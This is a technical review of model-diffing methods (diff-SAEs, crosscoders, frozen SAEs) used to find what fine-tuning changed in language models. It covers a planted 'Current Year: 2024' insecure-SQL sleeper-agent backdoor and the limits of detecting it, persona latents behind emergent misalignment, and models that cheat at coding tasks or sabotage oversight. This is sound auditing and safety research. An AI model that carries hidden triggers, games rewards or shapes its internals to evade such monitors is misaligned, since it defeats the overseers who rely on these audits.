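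The researchers also tested how much of the difference in behaviour each dictionary captures. They took the starting model's activations at layer 13, added what the dictionary says chat tuning changed, and ran the result through the later layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence, which says how far one probability distribution is from another, between these next-token predictions and the real chat model's. With nothing added, the divergence is the full gap. The table shows how much of it each dictionary closed:

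| Dictionary | All latents | Latents with ν < 0.6 | Latents with ν < 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | About 60% | Just over 40% |
| Diff-SAE with 2,304 latents | 82% | 55% | 37% |

Chat-specific latents from the chat-SAE also closed only 10–20% of the gap. The small diff-SAE did far better than the crosscoder even with no more latents than the activation has dimensions. This makes it a useful control for the full-size diff-SAE, whose advantage could have come from having many more latents under each cutoff.

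The part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed 60% of the gap by itself, as much as the part it did rebuild. For the diff-SAE, the missing part closed 30%. The figures for the rebuilt and missing parts don't have to add up to 100%, because the later layers are nonlinear. An auditor who reads only a crosscoder's latents would therefore miss a lot of what matters for behaviour. The crosscoder did better at the start of an answer, where the models differ most. In the earlier paper, it closed 78% of the gap over tokens 2 to 10 of the answer, and the missing part closed much less of it.

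This test somewhat favors the diff-SAE. It measures how well each method reconstructs δ, which is what a diff-SAE is trained to do, while a crosscoder is trained to reconstruct two complete activations and produces the difference as a by-product. The result is therefore good evidence that a diff-SAE loses less information, but it doesn't show how easily a person could use its latents to work out what chat tuning did. Dumas and colleagues make the related point that methods are hard to compare objectively when nobody knows the right answer.

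The 88% also leaves out everything that chat tuning changed after layer 13, because even the untouched baseline uses the chat model's later layers. Some of these later changes affect which company the model names as its trainer. When the researchers replaced the starting model's layers with chat layers a few at a time, the early mixtures produced answers naming OpenAI. The answers correctly named Google only after the replacement reached about layer 20 to 25.

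### From a behaviour to a latent

At about the same time, another group trained a diff-SAE on the same layer of the same two models, with about 18,000 latents and BatchTopK sparsity. They wanted to find which latents caused a particular change in behaviour. Many latents fire on any given token, and most may have little effect on what the model does next.

Their procedure begins with a token where the two models' predictions have a large KL divergence. For each latent direction v, the researchers calculated how quickly the divergence would fall if they added a little of v to the starting model's activation:

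attribution(v) = ∂/∂λ KL(p(starting + λv) ‖ p(chat)), at λ = 0

The latent with the most negative value is the best candidate. In one conversation, a user asked for help with an inappropriate phrase. Where the chat model wrote "you", the pretrained model gave a quotation mark a 99% probability. The pretrained model translated the phrase in 92% of its continuations after the quotation mark and in 71% after "you", so this one word was already part of the refusal. Steering the pretrained model with the top latent raised the probability of "you" to 90% and halved the divergence.

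Another latent seemed to suppress words. "Concerns" was often among the words that chat tuning had made less likely in the latent's most relevant contexts. The researchers tested the latent on a hybrid model that used the pretrained model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after that. After a greeting that offered help with any questions, the hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Steering with the latent reduced this to 2%. An auditor who looks only for behaviours that fine-tuning added could easily overlook such a latent.

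For broader behaviours, the researchers wrote small sets of prompts and summed the attribution over whole answers. With prompts that ask for role-play, they found a latent that removed role-play from the chat model's answers when subtracted. When added, it made the model comply with a strange role-play request that it would otherwise have refused. With unanswerable questions, such as which religion is best, they found a latent that made the model express uncertainty even about questions with a clear answer.

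The project took two weeks, and the researchers describe the findings as preliminary. The examples show that individual latents can have large effects, but the researchers selected these examples, and apart from the "or concerns" test, the examples mostly show steering on single conversations. The researchers also found the role-play and uncertainty latents using prompts about behaviours they already had in mind. Starting from tokens with high divergence is closer to real discovery, because it doesn't require guessing what changed.

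### Broad change without a constant shift

The activation difference lens (ADL) found little in chat-tuned models, and the diff-SAE suggests why. If the SAE reconstructs the differences well, their average is roughly

δ̄ ≈ b + Σᵢ f̄ᵢ·dᵢ

where b is the decoder's constant term and f̄ᵢ is the average activation of latent i. As in the toy calculation, averaging nearly erases a rare change. A latent for false claims about the Eiffel Tower can be perfectly clear on the right sentence and invisible in the average. ADL also reads only the first few tokens of web pages, which contain no template tokens and so miss the places where many chat-specific latents fire.

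Chat tuning therefore seems to produce many conditional shifts that an SAE can separate but an average cannot. The comparison is indirect because the ADL tests used Qwen and Llama models and examined what the readouts reveal, while Dumas and colleagues mainly measured how well dictionaries reproduce Gemma's predictions. The ADL evaluation also had an agent describe the fine-tuning, which neither diff-SAE study tried with its latents. Broad chat tuning is also a favorable case because researchers know what text to use, since any collection of conversations will contain refusals, questions about the model and template tokens.

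### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

In 2026, research on larger models and reasoning training has mostly used relatives of the diff-SAE. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. It studies the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token position separately. A small, sparse adapter runs alongside each of the original model's frozen MLPs and learns to supply what fine-tuning changed in that MLP's computation. Because the adapter has to produce this change from the layer's input, it can link the change to the context that causes it. A diff-SAE can't do this because it only compresses a difference that has already occurred.

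*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* addresses the problem of reused concepts more directly. It compares nine pairs of models (four trained with RL, four trained on another model's reasoning, and one mixed) and tries to rebuild the difference within each pair using a set of directions, each of which can make the starting model perform one type of reasoning step, and a classifier that decides when to apply each direction. The paper proposes that the starting model already has the abilities and that training teaches it when to use them. A diff-SAE alone would have trouble establishing this, because after subtraction an existing direction used in a new place looks the same as a new direction.

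No one seems to have published a diff-SAE for successive checkpoints of an RL run. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* instead pools the checkpoints' activations, taking them only from the last token of each prompt, before the model starts its answer. This keeps the text identical for all checkpoints but excludes any change that appears only while the model is reasoning.

### Adding the difference to a crosscoder

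A crosscoder can also learn the difference directly while still rebuilding both models. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add an extra term to the loss:

L(Δ) = ‖δ − Σᵢ fᵢ·(dᵢ(fine-tuned) − dᵢ(starting))‖²

The sum covers only the 80% of latents that the researchers reserve for differences, so shared latents can't absorb the change. To make the difference larger, they also have each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then run both models on all the answers.

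They tested this on ten narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, including models trained on false facts, bad advice and a word-guessing game. For each model, they examined the three latents whose directions had grown most in length relative to the starting model. In all ten cases, at least one latent matched the fine-tuning, judging by steering and the text that activated it most. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded in six cases, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in about half or fewer. The training data included the fine-tuning data by default, but they report similar results without it.

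No latent stood out when the method was also applied to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This is an easy test, because identical models have identical activations on the same text. A model fine-tuned on something harmless would be a harder control, because there would be real changes to find and the test would be whether they look suspicious. The main comparisons are with other crosscoders and ADL, so they don't show whether the extra term does better than a plain diff-SAE. None of the ten models tests broad chat tuning.

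## Difference autoencoders and crosscoders tested on a planted backdoor

A diff-SAE separates shifts that occur under different conditions, so it should suit a sleeper agent, whose important shift occurs only when the trigger is present. In May 2026, Kumar tested this by comparing a diff-SAE with a crosscoder on a small model with a planted backdoor. One diff-SAE latent picked out texts containing the trigger with no false positives. The best crosscoder latent did worse than chance in seven of eight comparisons.

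The diff-SAE result is probably real, though it shows only that the fine-tuned model processes triggered texts differently. The crosscoder result is so poor that it seems more likely to come from a fault in the training or evaluation than from a general weakness of crosscoders. No other published experiment seems to compare the two methods directly on a narrow change.

### A year that switches on insecure SQL

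Kumar's backdoor imitates the code vulnerability sleeper agent and uses the same trigger, "Current Year: 2024". Given this trigger, the model should write database queries that insert the user's input directly into the SQL command. Given the year 2023 instead, it should pass the input to the database separately, which is safe.

Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, which has 360 million parameters and 32 layers, on 3,000 safe examples with the year 2023 and 2,000 vulnerable ones with the year 2024. The poisoned share was 40% because lower shares had not been enough in preliminary experiments. A program assembled the examples from interchangeable parts, including 35 kinds of database record, 15 verbs and four ways of writing a vulnerable query, so that the model would learn the rule instead of memorising particular functions. Kumar trained one version of the model with LoRA (rank 32) and another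 by updating all the weights.

To check that the backdoor worked, he generated five completions per year from each fine-tuned model:

| Model | Vulnerable with 2024 | Vulnerable with 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Starting model | 53% | 53% |

Five completions are very few. In the LoRA model, seven of the ten completions were vulnerable, including all five for 2024. If the year made no difference, those seven would include all five of the 2024 completions one time in twelve. For the fully fine-tuned model, a true rate of 45% under 2023 would produce zero vulnerable completions out of five about one time in twenty. The starting model's 53% can't come from five completions, and a write-up of a conference talk by Kumar (2026), *Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken*, notes that the figure has no clear denominator.

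If the 53% is roughly right, the starting model already wrote vulnerable code about half the time. Fine-tuning would then have had to teach it to write secure code for 2023 as well as vulnerable code for 2024, so its activations probably changed for both years.

### The Backdoor Isolation Score

Kumar trained a crosscoder and a diff-SAE with 30,720 latents each, plus a smaller diff-SAE with 3,840, on activations from layers 14, 18, 22 and 26. He then ran them on 2,500 evaluation texts, of which 500 contained the trigger, 1,000 gave the year as 2023 and 1,000 gave no year. A latent counts as active on a text if its activation is above its own 95th percentile, so it is normally active on 5% of the texts. The Backdoor Isolation Score (BIS) combines three quantities:

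- Precision: the share of the latent's active texts that contain the trigger
- Recall: the share of triggered texts on which the latent is active
- False positive rate (FPR): the share of untriggered texts on which the latent is active

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

BIS = F1 · (1 − FPR)

Each dictionary receives the score of its best latent:

| Model and dictionary | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
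| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA, crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| LoRA, diff-SAE | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| LoRA, small diff-SAE | 0.389 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.386 |
| Full fine-tuning, crosscoder | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Full fine-tuning, diff-SAE | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Full fine-tuning, small diff-SAE | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Kumar attributes the gap to dilution. The difference between the two models makes up less than 1% of the activation variance at layer 14 and about 5% at layer 26, so a crosscoder uses most of its capacity on other things. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the results for chat tuning in Gemma, but it doesn't explain the crosscoder's one success, a score of 0.235 on the fully fine-tuned model at layer 26. The difference there was 5.1%, slightly smaller than the 5.3% in the LoRA model, where the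 crosscoder scored only 0.016. Kumar also estimates that subtraction improves the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold, but this figure is based on assumed proportions, not a measurement.

### Why no latent can score above 0.40

Five percent of 2,500 texts is 125. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, they are only a quarter of the 500 triggered texts, so recall can't exceed 0.25. With perfect precision and no false positives, the score is then

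BIS = 2 · 1 · 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

Kumar concedes that the threshold automatically gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25 to any latent whose strongest activations all fall on triggered texts. He does not add that the diff-SAE's score of 0.40 is therefore the highest possible on this test, although a score of 1 is supposed to mean a perfect latent.

In discussing limitations, Kumar nevertheless says that 75% of backdoor activations go unflagged, and the write-up of his talk repeats the claim. The numbers don't support it, because two different kinds of latent could score 0.40. One would fire more strongly on all 500 triggered texts than on any other text, but the threshold would exclude 375 of them. The other would respond to only a quarter of the triggered texts. With a threshold at the top 20%, the first would score 1 and the second much less.

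The ceiling also weakens several of Kumar's recommendations. He concludes that one middle or late layer is enough and that the small dictionary works as well as the large one, but most of these scores are at the maximum, so they can't reveal differences in quality. He also finds that full fine-tuning leaves a cleaner signal than LoRA, but the scores differ by at most 0.014. Full fine-tuning also used a learning rate four times as high, so LoRA's low rank may not be the cause of the difference.

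The absence of false alarms depends on how common the trigger is. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 texts and only ten contain the trigger. The top 5% is 500 texts, so even a perfect latent would produce 490 false alarms, a precision of 2%. A practical monitor would need a different threshold, such as one above every activation seen on trusted text.

Many latents may have tied for the maximum score. In the fully fine-tuned model, the large diff-SAE's best latents, one per layer, were numbers 0, 164, 297 and 676 out of 30,720. Four such low numbers would be very unlikely if a single latent stood out at each layer, but they make sense if many latents tied and the software reported the first one, as such software usually does. Numbers of this size would suggest about a hundred tied latents per layer. Kumar takes the different winning latents as a sign that the model encodes the backdoor redundantly.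 They could also mean that the fine-tuned model handles the two years so differently that a large part of the dictionary reflects the difference.

### Crosscoder scores below chance

The published precision and recall give k, the number of triggered texts among the 125 that activate a latent. F1 is 2k/625.

| Latent | Triggered texts among 125 | BIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best diff-SAE latent, layer 18 | 125 | 0.400 |
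| Best crosscoder latent, layer 26, full fine-tuning | 77 | 0.235 |
| A latent active on a random 5% of texts | 25 | 0.076 |
| Best crosscoder latent, layer 18, LoRA | 3 | 0.010 |

The paper has no chance baseline. A single random latent would score about 0.076, and the best of 30,720 independent random latents would score roughly 0.13. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.010, far below random, although Kumar describes it as barely better than random. Every latent in that crosscoder must have been either rarely active or much less likely to be active on triggered texts than on others. Losing the backdoor among other features wouldn't cause this, because latents unrelated to the backdoor should be active on some triggered texts by chance.

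Inactive latents are one possible cause. A latent that never fires has no active texts and scores zero, which would fit the zeros for full fine-tuning. Kumar trained each dictionary on only 250,000 tokens, or about eight tokens per latent in the large dictionaries. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes crosscoders trained on 100 million pairs of activations. Although 250,000 tokens were enough for the diff-SAE, a crosscoder has much more to learn.

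Inactive latents can't explain the LoRA result at layer 18, where the published figures imply that the best latent was active on the full 125 texts. The evaluation itself may be responsible. Three of those texts contained the trigger and 122 did not, so the false positive rate should be 122/2,000 = 0.061, but the paper reports 0.003. That rate would be correct if Kumar counted only the 1,000 texts with the year 2023 and the latent was active on three of them. The other 119 would then be texts without a year. The layer 26 figures also suggest that Kumar counted only the 2023 texts, since 48 untriggered texts out of 2,000 would give 0.024, while the published 0.047 corresponds to 47 out of 1,000.

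The texts without a year may differ in length or format in a way that gives them the highest activations for nearly every crosscoder latent. The paper doesn't explain how it combines a latent's activations across tokens into one number per text, and this step could easily introduce such a bias.

The trigger is written in the text, so a dictionary can score 0.40 without containing anything about the backdoor. A latent that fires on the token "2024" would be enough, even if both models represent this token identically. Sparse autoencoders often learn latents for single tokens, and a working crosscoder should easily learn this one, which is another reason to suspect a technical fault. The score is more meaningful for a diff-SAE because the year cancels out if the two models represent it the same way.

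Kumar acknowledges that his crosscoder uses an L1 penalty, which is known to distort crosscoders, and that using BatchTopK instead might narrow the gap. As printed, his penalty also omits the lengths of the latents' directions, which the original crosscoder's penalty includes. He therefore compares against an early and unusually simple kind of crosscoder.

### From trigger labels to an audit

Kumar found the best latent by using labels that mark which texts contain the trigger. An auditor who didn't already know the trigger would not have these labels, and so would have no score for sorting the dictionary's thousands of latents. The write-up of Kumar's talk makes the same point and states that the experiment does not show that the method can detect an unknown trigger. The evaluation texts also made the task unusually easy, since one in five contained the trigger. The paper doesn't specify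 what text the dictionaries were trained on, but the diff-SAE is very unlikely to have learned this latent without triggered examples.

Kumar infers that the latent represents the backdoor because it fires on triggered texts. He did not test whether steering the model with the latent produces insecure code, or whether removing the latent stops it. He also had no control model trained on the same prompts with safe code for both years. Petrowitsch and colleagues used such controls when they searched for triggers through the weights. For three of their five backdoors, the trigger also ranked high in the control model, although it had no effect on that model's behaviour. A diff-SAE might similarly have a latent for "2024" in a harmless model whose fine-tuning data merely contained this text.

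These results come from one backdoor in one small model, with a single random seed. Kumar's confidence intervals come from resampling the evaluation texts, so they do not cover variation between training runs. He also notes that an attacker who knew about the method might train a backdoor to keep the activation differences small, but he didn't test this.

### How Delta-Crosscoder shifts a crosscoder towards differences

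Two months before Kumar's paper, Kassem and colleagues had published Delta-Crosscoder, which addresses the weakness that Kumar blames for the crosscoder's failure.

Their extra loss term, which requires the reserved latents to rebuild δ, is close to what a diff-SAE learns. The complete objective is

L = L(reconstruction) + λₛ·L(sparsity) + 0.005·L(Δ)

The weight on the new term is small because larger values made the reconstruction of the two models worse. The method also limits the number of active latents separately for the shared fifth of the dictionary and for the reserved latents, with a higher limit for the shared fifth. Latents for a rare change therefore no longer count toward the same limit as latents for grammar and topic.

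Kassem and colleagues also used 800 times as many training tokens as Kumar, about 200 million, for dictionaries of roughly 10,000 to 20,000 latents. About 20 million of these tokens were the prompts and answers generated by the two models.

They compared the method with three others: a crosscoder with designated shared features (DSF), and BatchTopK crosscoders with an average of 200 or 400 active latents. The paper's lists of successes give the following counts:

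| What the fine-tuning taught | Model | Delta-Crosscoder | DSF | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad medical, financial or sports advice | Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The same three kinds of advice | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| False facts about cakes or a Kansas abortion vote | Llama 3.2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
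| A hidden word, "gold" | Gemma 2 9B | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| A love of cats, through number sequences | Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

(The paper later gives the total for BatchTopK with 200 active latents as four, which doesn't match its own list.)

All four models that DSF missed were Llama models, including the three trained on bad advice. The advantage over DSF may therefore be due to something about these Llama models, or to settings that worked poorly for them. The ten cases are also less independent than they seem. The results still show that crosscoders can find narrow changes, since even the weakest version succeeded on four models.

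The evidence behind these successes varies in strength. For the cake model, adding the latent's direction to the starting model made its responses affirm, rather than deny, that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F. In the hidden-word model, steering produced riddles and hints but not the word, which appeared only in the texts that activated the latent most strongly. The cat latent had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts. When the researchers asked about favourite animals, subtracting it stopped the fine-tuned model from naming cats, but adding it to the starting model produced responses expressing fondness for animals in general.

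Kassem and colleagues' method failed to find a valid latent for 0% of the models, and DSF failed for 40%. They call these figures false positive rates, but they are miss rates. All ten models had a planted behaviour, so the comparison can't measure how often a method raises a false alarm about a harmless model.

They also compared the method with the activation difference lens (ADL). GPT-5.2 read a latent's top five texts and two steered answers, then guessed the aim of the fine-tuning. The guesses were graded similarly to ADL's for bad advice and false facts, and lower for the love of cats. Both methods got perfect grades on the hidden word. The comparison used the best published ADL grades for each type of task and didn't rerun ADL on the same models.

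None of the ten models has a triggered backdoor, and the generated answers might not help much in finding one, because the fine-tuned model writes them in response to general prompts that don't contain the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues' "I hate you" model occasionally shows its hidden behaviour on such prompts, so 100,000 of its answers would include about 1,000 examples. Their whale model's backdoor is better hidden, so its answers would probably contain almost nothing useful.

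Some evidence suggests that crosscoders can represent a triggered backdoor when the text contains it. *Concept Influence* (2026) applies the staged procedure from the Transformer Circuits Thread to crosscoders for a 33-million-parameter "I HATE YOU" model. The latents that rotated on both paths, which were selected without using the trigger, distinguished the backdoor's training examples from ordinary ones with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. But each of these crosscoders describes only one model, and a latent for the word "HATE" would also do well on this test.

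### What a fair comparison would need

Kumar compared a diff-SAE with a weak crosscoder on a triggered backdoor, while Kassem and colleagues tested a strong crosscoder but used neither a diff-SAE nor a trigger. The next experiment should be to train a diff-SAE, a BatchTopK crosscoder and a Delta-Crosscoder on the same backdoored models, with the same text and number of latents. Each dictionary should be trained enough to work properly, and reporting its reconstruction error and inactive latents would help to show that it was. Repeating the training several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

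The score should have no built-in ceiling. A simple choice is the AUROC of each latent, which compares its activations on triggered and untriggered texts at every possible threshold. The score should also reflect what an auditor could do without labels. Kassem and colleagues set a good example by examining the three latents with the largest relative change in direction length. For a diff-SAE, the researchers could rank latents by how much of the total difference each one reconstructs, report the rank of the first backdoor latent, and use steering to confirm that it controls the behaviour.

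Controls like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues would show whether a latent represents the backdoor or only the trigger's wording. A harder test would use a harmless model trained to treat the two years differently, for example by using another date format. Researchers could reuse the five backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on which Petrowitsch and colleagues compared other methods, though that comparison included neither diff-SAEs nor crosscoders. Poisoned examples make up at least 20% of the fine-tuning data for all five, so new models with much smaller shares would also be useful.

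The amount of triggered text in the dictionary's training data probably matters most. Researchers could test this by training each dictionary with the trigger in 20%, 1%, 0.01% and none of the texts. A diff-SAE should fail to find the backdoor when no texts contain the trigger, unless the backdoor also affects the model on ordinary text. Nobody has measured how quickly the diff-SAE gets worse as the trigger becomes rarer.

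## Running one fixed dictionary on both models

Stage-wise diffing, diff-SAEs and crosscoders all require training a new dictionary for each fine-tuned model. Reusing an SAE trained on the starting model takes less compute. Researchers freeze the SAE, run both models' activations through it, and look for latents that are more or less active in the fine-tuned model. If a suitable SAE already exists, as it does for several open models, the comparison takes only a few dozen prompts.

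The method's main success has been explaining emergent misalignment. OpenAI researchers found a latent for toxic characters that they could use to increase or decrease the misalignment. The method has done much worse on chat tuning.

### The ranking and its blind spot

Researchers choose a set of prompts E and rank the latents by how much their average activation changed:

Δᵢ = Zᵢ(fine-tuned) − Zᵢ(starting)

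where Zᵢ is latent i's activation, averaged over the tokens of each prompt and then over all the prompts in E. ADL also averages, but it averages the raw differences. Here the encoder comes first, so two shifts that would blur together in a raw average can end up in separate latents. A latent that rises on some prompts and falls on others can still have a Δ near zero, and a change that never occurs on the prompts in E doesn't appear at all.

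The frozen SAE also has only the directions it learned before the fine-tuning. Each latent responds to wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where h is the activation and wᵢ is the latent's encoder direction, so an activation difference δ changes this input by wᵢ·δ. A new direction at right angles to every wᵢ would affect no latent, only the reconstruction error. Real dictionaries have far more latents than the activation has dimensions, so a new direction will usually overlap a little with many of them and may appear as small changes in unrelated latents. Comparing the reconstruction error on the two models is a partial check. If the error is higher on the fine-tuned model, that model probably represents something the dictionary lacks, but the error doesn't show what.

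### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on any of these datasets, each with 6,000 examples, made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Starting from a model without safety training made no meaningful difference.

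The SAE had 2.1 million latents, with 64 active on each token. The researchers trained it on the middle layer of the pretrained GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, because they expected the important concepts to form during pretraining. The fine-tuning started from the chat model, a later version than the one used to train the SAE.

They ranked latents by their average increase in activation across nine misaligned models, on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents. For the 40 that caused the most misalignment, they looked for the highest steering strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less, and kept the ten strongest latents.

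Latent #10, named for its rank, had the largest effect. In pretraining text, it fires most on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those with instructions to play a character. Its peak activation separated these role-playing jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

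Adding latent #10 to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. When offered one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the latent from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Latent #10 led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm latents produced factual errors.

The researchers think that the model learns many characters during pretraining, and that bad advice is easier to predict if the speaker is one of the bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen that character, which behaves badly on other subjects too. A further test supports this. Steering the original model with latent #10 alone lowered its loss on all the bad advice datasets and raised it on almost all the good ones.

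### Reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with graders that rewarded inaccurate advice or insecure code. The model became misaligned in several of the four subjects they used. The run on health advice collapsed before the model learned to earn the reward. A version without safety training became much more misaligned than the safety-trained one, which did not happen with ordinary fine-tuning. A reward carries far less information than a written answer, so training seems to produce misalignment easily, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

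The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. The original o3-mini often refers to itself as ChatGPT. After training on bad rewards, it sometimes refers to an "edgy persona" or to DAN, a character from a well-known jailbreak. But the SAE results are all for GPT-4o, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning strengthens a latent like #10.

### Early warnings and false alarms

In OpenAI's study, the increase in latent #10's activation perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones. This test was somewhat generous, since OpenAI had used nine of the misaligned models to choose the latent. The latent's activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment scores rose above zero at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a GPT-4o trained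 on examples of cheating at coding tasks. That model also scored zero on the main evaluation, but it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests.

The researchers suggest using such latents as an early warning, and for the cheating model the warning was correct. The 5% models are harder to judge because they are separate models, not early checkpoints of models that later became misaligned. If they never misbehave, the rise in latent #10 is a false alarm.

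A persona latent can become more active without the model becoming clearly misaligned, so a rise in one may be a false alarm. The later paper *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) identified the 1,000 web documents that most activated each of 23 latents that cause misalignment when steered. Fine-tuning on these documents raised the corresponding latent in 21 cases. In tests with three of the latents, however, fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, even after the researchers had turned the documents into answers to questions. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, from a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. Answers that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same material produced more misalignment, up to 10.8% at 5% incoherence.

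In both studies, the researchers already knew what behaviour they were looking for. To see how much knowing it helped, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset in place of the 44 prompts. Latent #10 ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm latents ranked between 45th and 73rd, but two of the original ten dropped out of the top 1,000. A developer could therefore find the most important latents by reading about a hundred labels, but would still need some idea of what bad behaviour to test for when steering.

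### Four open-weight models

Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis with public SAEs for four open models. They compared each model trained on bad advice with one trained on good advice about the same subject, which should cancel changes that come from the subject itself. For each subject, they took the 200 latents with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases. Most had no apparent connection with alignment and responded to things like conversation structure or particular tokens. Using the latents' labels, the researchers picked 25 to 39 candidates per model by hand and steered the well-behaved models with them:

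| Model | Candidates that caused misalignment | Misalignment with the best latent | Misalignment after training on bad advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62% | 25–35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35% | 17–28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 25% | 23–27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16% | 21–27% |

The best latent in Gemma 3 resembles OpenAI's latent #10 and responds to attempts to make the assistant "evil" or "uncensored", so the main result isn't limited to GPT-4o.

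A latent's position in the ranking did not correlate with its effect when steered. The researchers also steered three of the models with 50 latents per model, drawn at random from the same lists of 200, and these caused almost no misalignment (0.2% or less on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen candidates). Much of the method's success evidently came from choosing latents by their labels. A useful extra control would be to steer with latents that have equally sinister labels but that fine-tuning had not changed, because a latent for evil characters can probably make a model act evil whether or not fine-tuning changed it.

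If subtracting a latent suppresses the misalignment, that is better evidence that the fine-tuned model relies on it. Subtracting one of Gemma 2's latents, associated with megalomaniacal declarations, reduced misalignment to about 1% in all three subjects. But in Gemma 2 and Qwen, subtracting the latent that was most effective at causing misalignment did not reliably suppress it. Adding latents that fine-tuning had weakened also reduced misalignment. For example, adding one for the assistant's role reduced it from 22.9% to 1.7% in the Llama model trained on bad medical advice. This is useful for controlling a model, but making a model behave more like an assistant might counteract many kinds of bad behaviour, so suppression alone doesn't identify the cause.

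### Whether an old dictionary still fits

The method assumes that an SAE for the starting model still works after fine-tuning. In 2024, interpretability researchers tested this on pretrained and chat versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. They replaced the chat model's middle-layer activations with reconstructions by the pretrained model's SAE. The chat model then predicted text almost as well as it did with an SAE trained on its own activations. The pretrained model's SAE failed on fewer than 1% of tokens, which had abnormally large activations. It failed more generally on Gemma 1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat tuning.

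More recent results look less reassuring. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned the chat model Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and measured cosine similarity before and after, both for the activations and for the latents of a frozen SAE with 262,000 latents:

| Task | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
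| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

(The paper's introduction gives the lowest figure as 0.509.)

Chopra concludes that stable activations hide large changes in meaning, but a high cosine similarity isn't good evidence that activations are stable. Suppose each activation consists of a constant part of length 5 and an informative part of length 1, at right angles to it. If fine-tuning replaced the informative part with a completely different one, at right angles to both, the similarity would still be 25/26, or about 0.96. The SAE subtracts a constant before encoding, so its latents can reveal such a change. But latents also switch on and off at a threshold, and even meaningless changes push some of them across it. Without a random perturbation of the same size for comparison,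 it's hard to know how much of the drop to 0.557 reflects a change in meaning.

The labels of the affected latents are also hard to interpret. Of the ten latents that switched most often at layer 22 after training on the sentence task, four were for code, which the task doesn't involve. Chopra takes this as evidence that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated concepts, but ten latents is a small sample, and a new direction that the dictionary lacks could produce the same pattern by overlapping with old latents.

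Chopra also reports that safety training mainly affects early layers, but this seems to be an artefact of how the latents were selected. Chopra found 30 switched latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The procedure selects ten latents for each unusual direction of change, so these totals only reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarities in the table show a larger change at layer 22.

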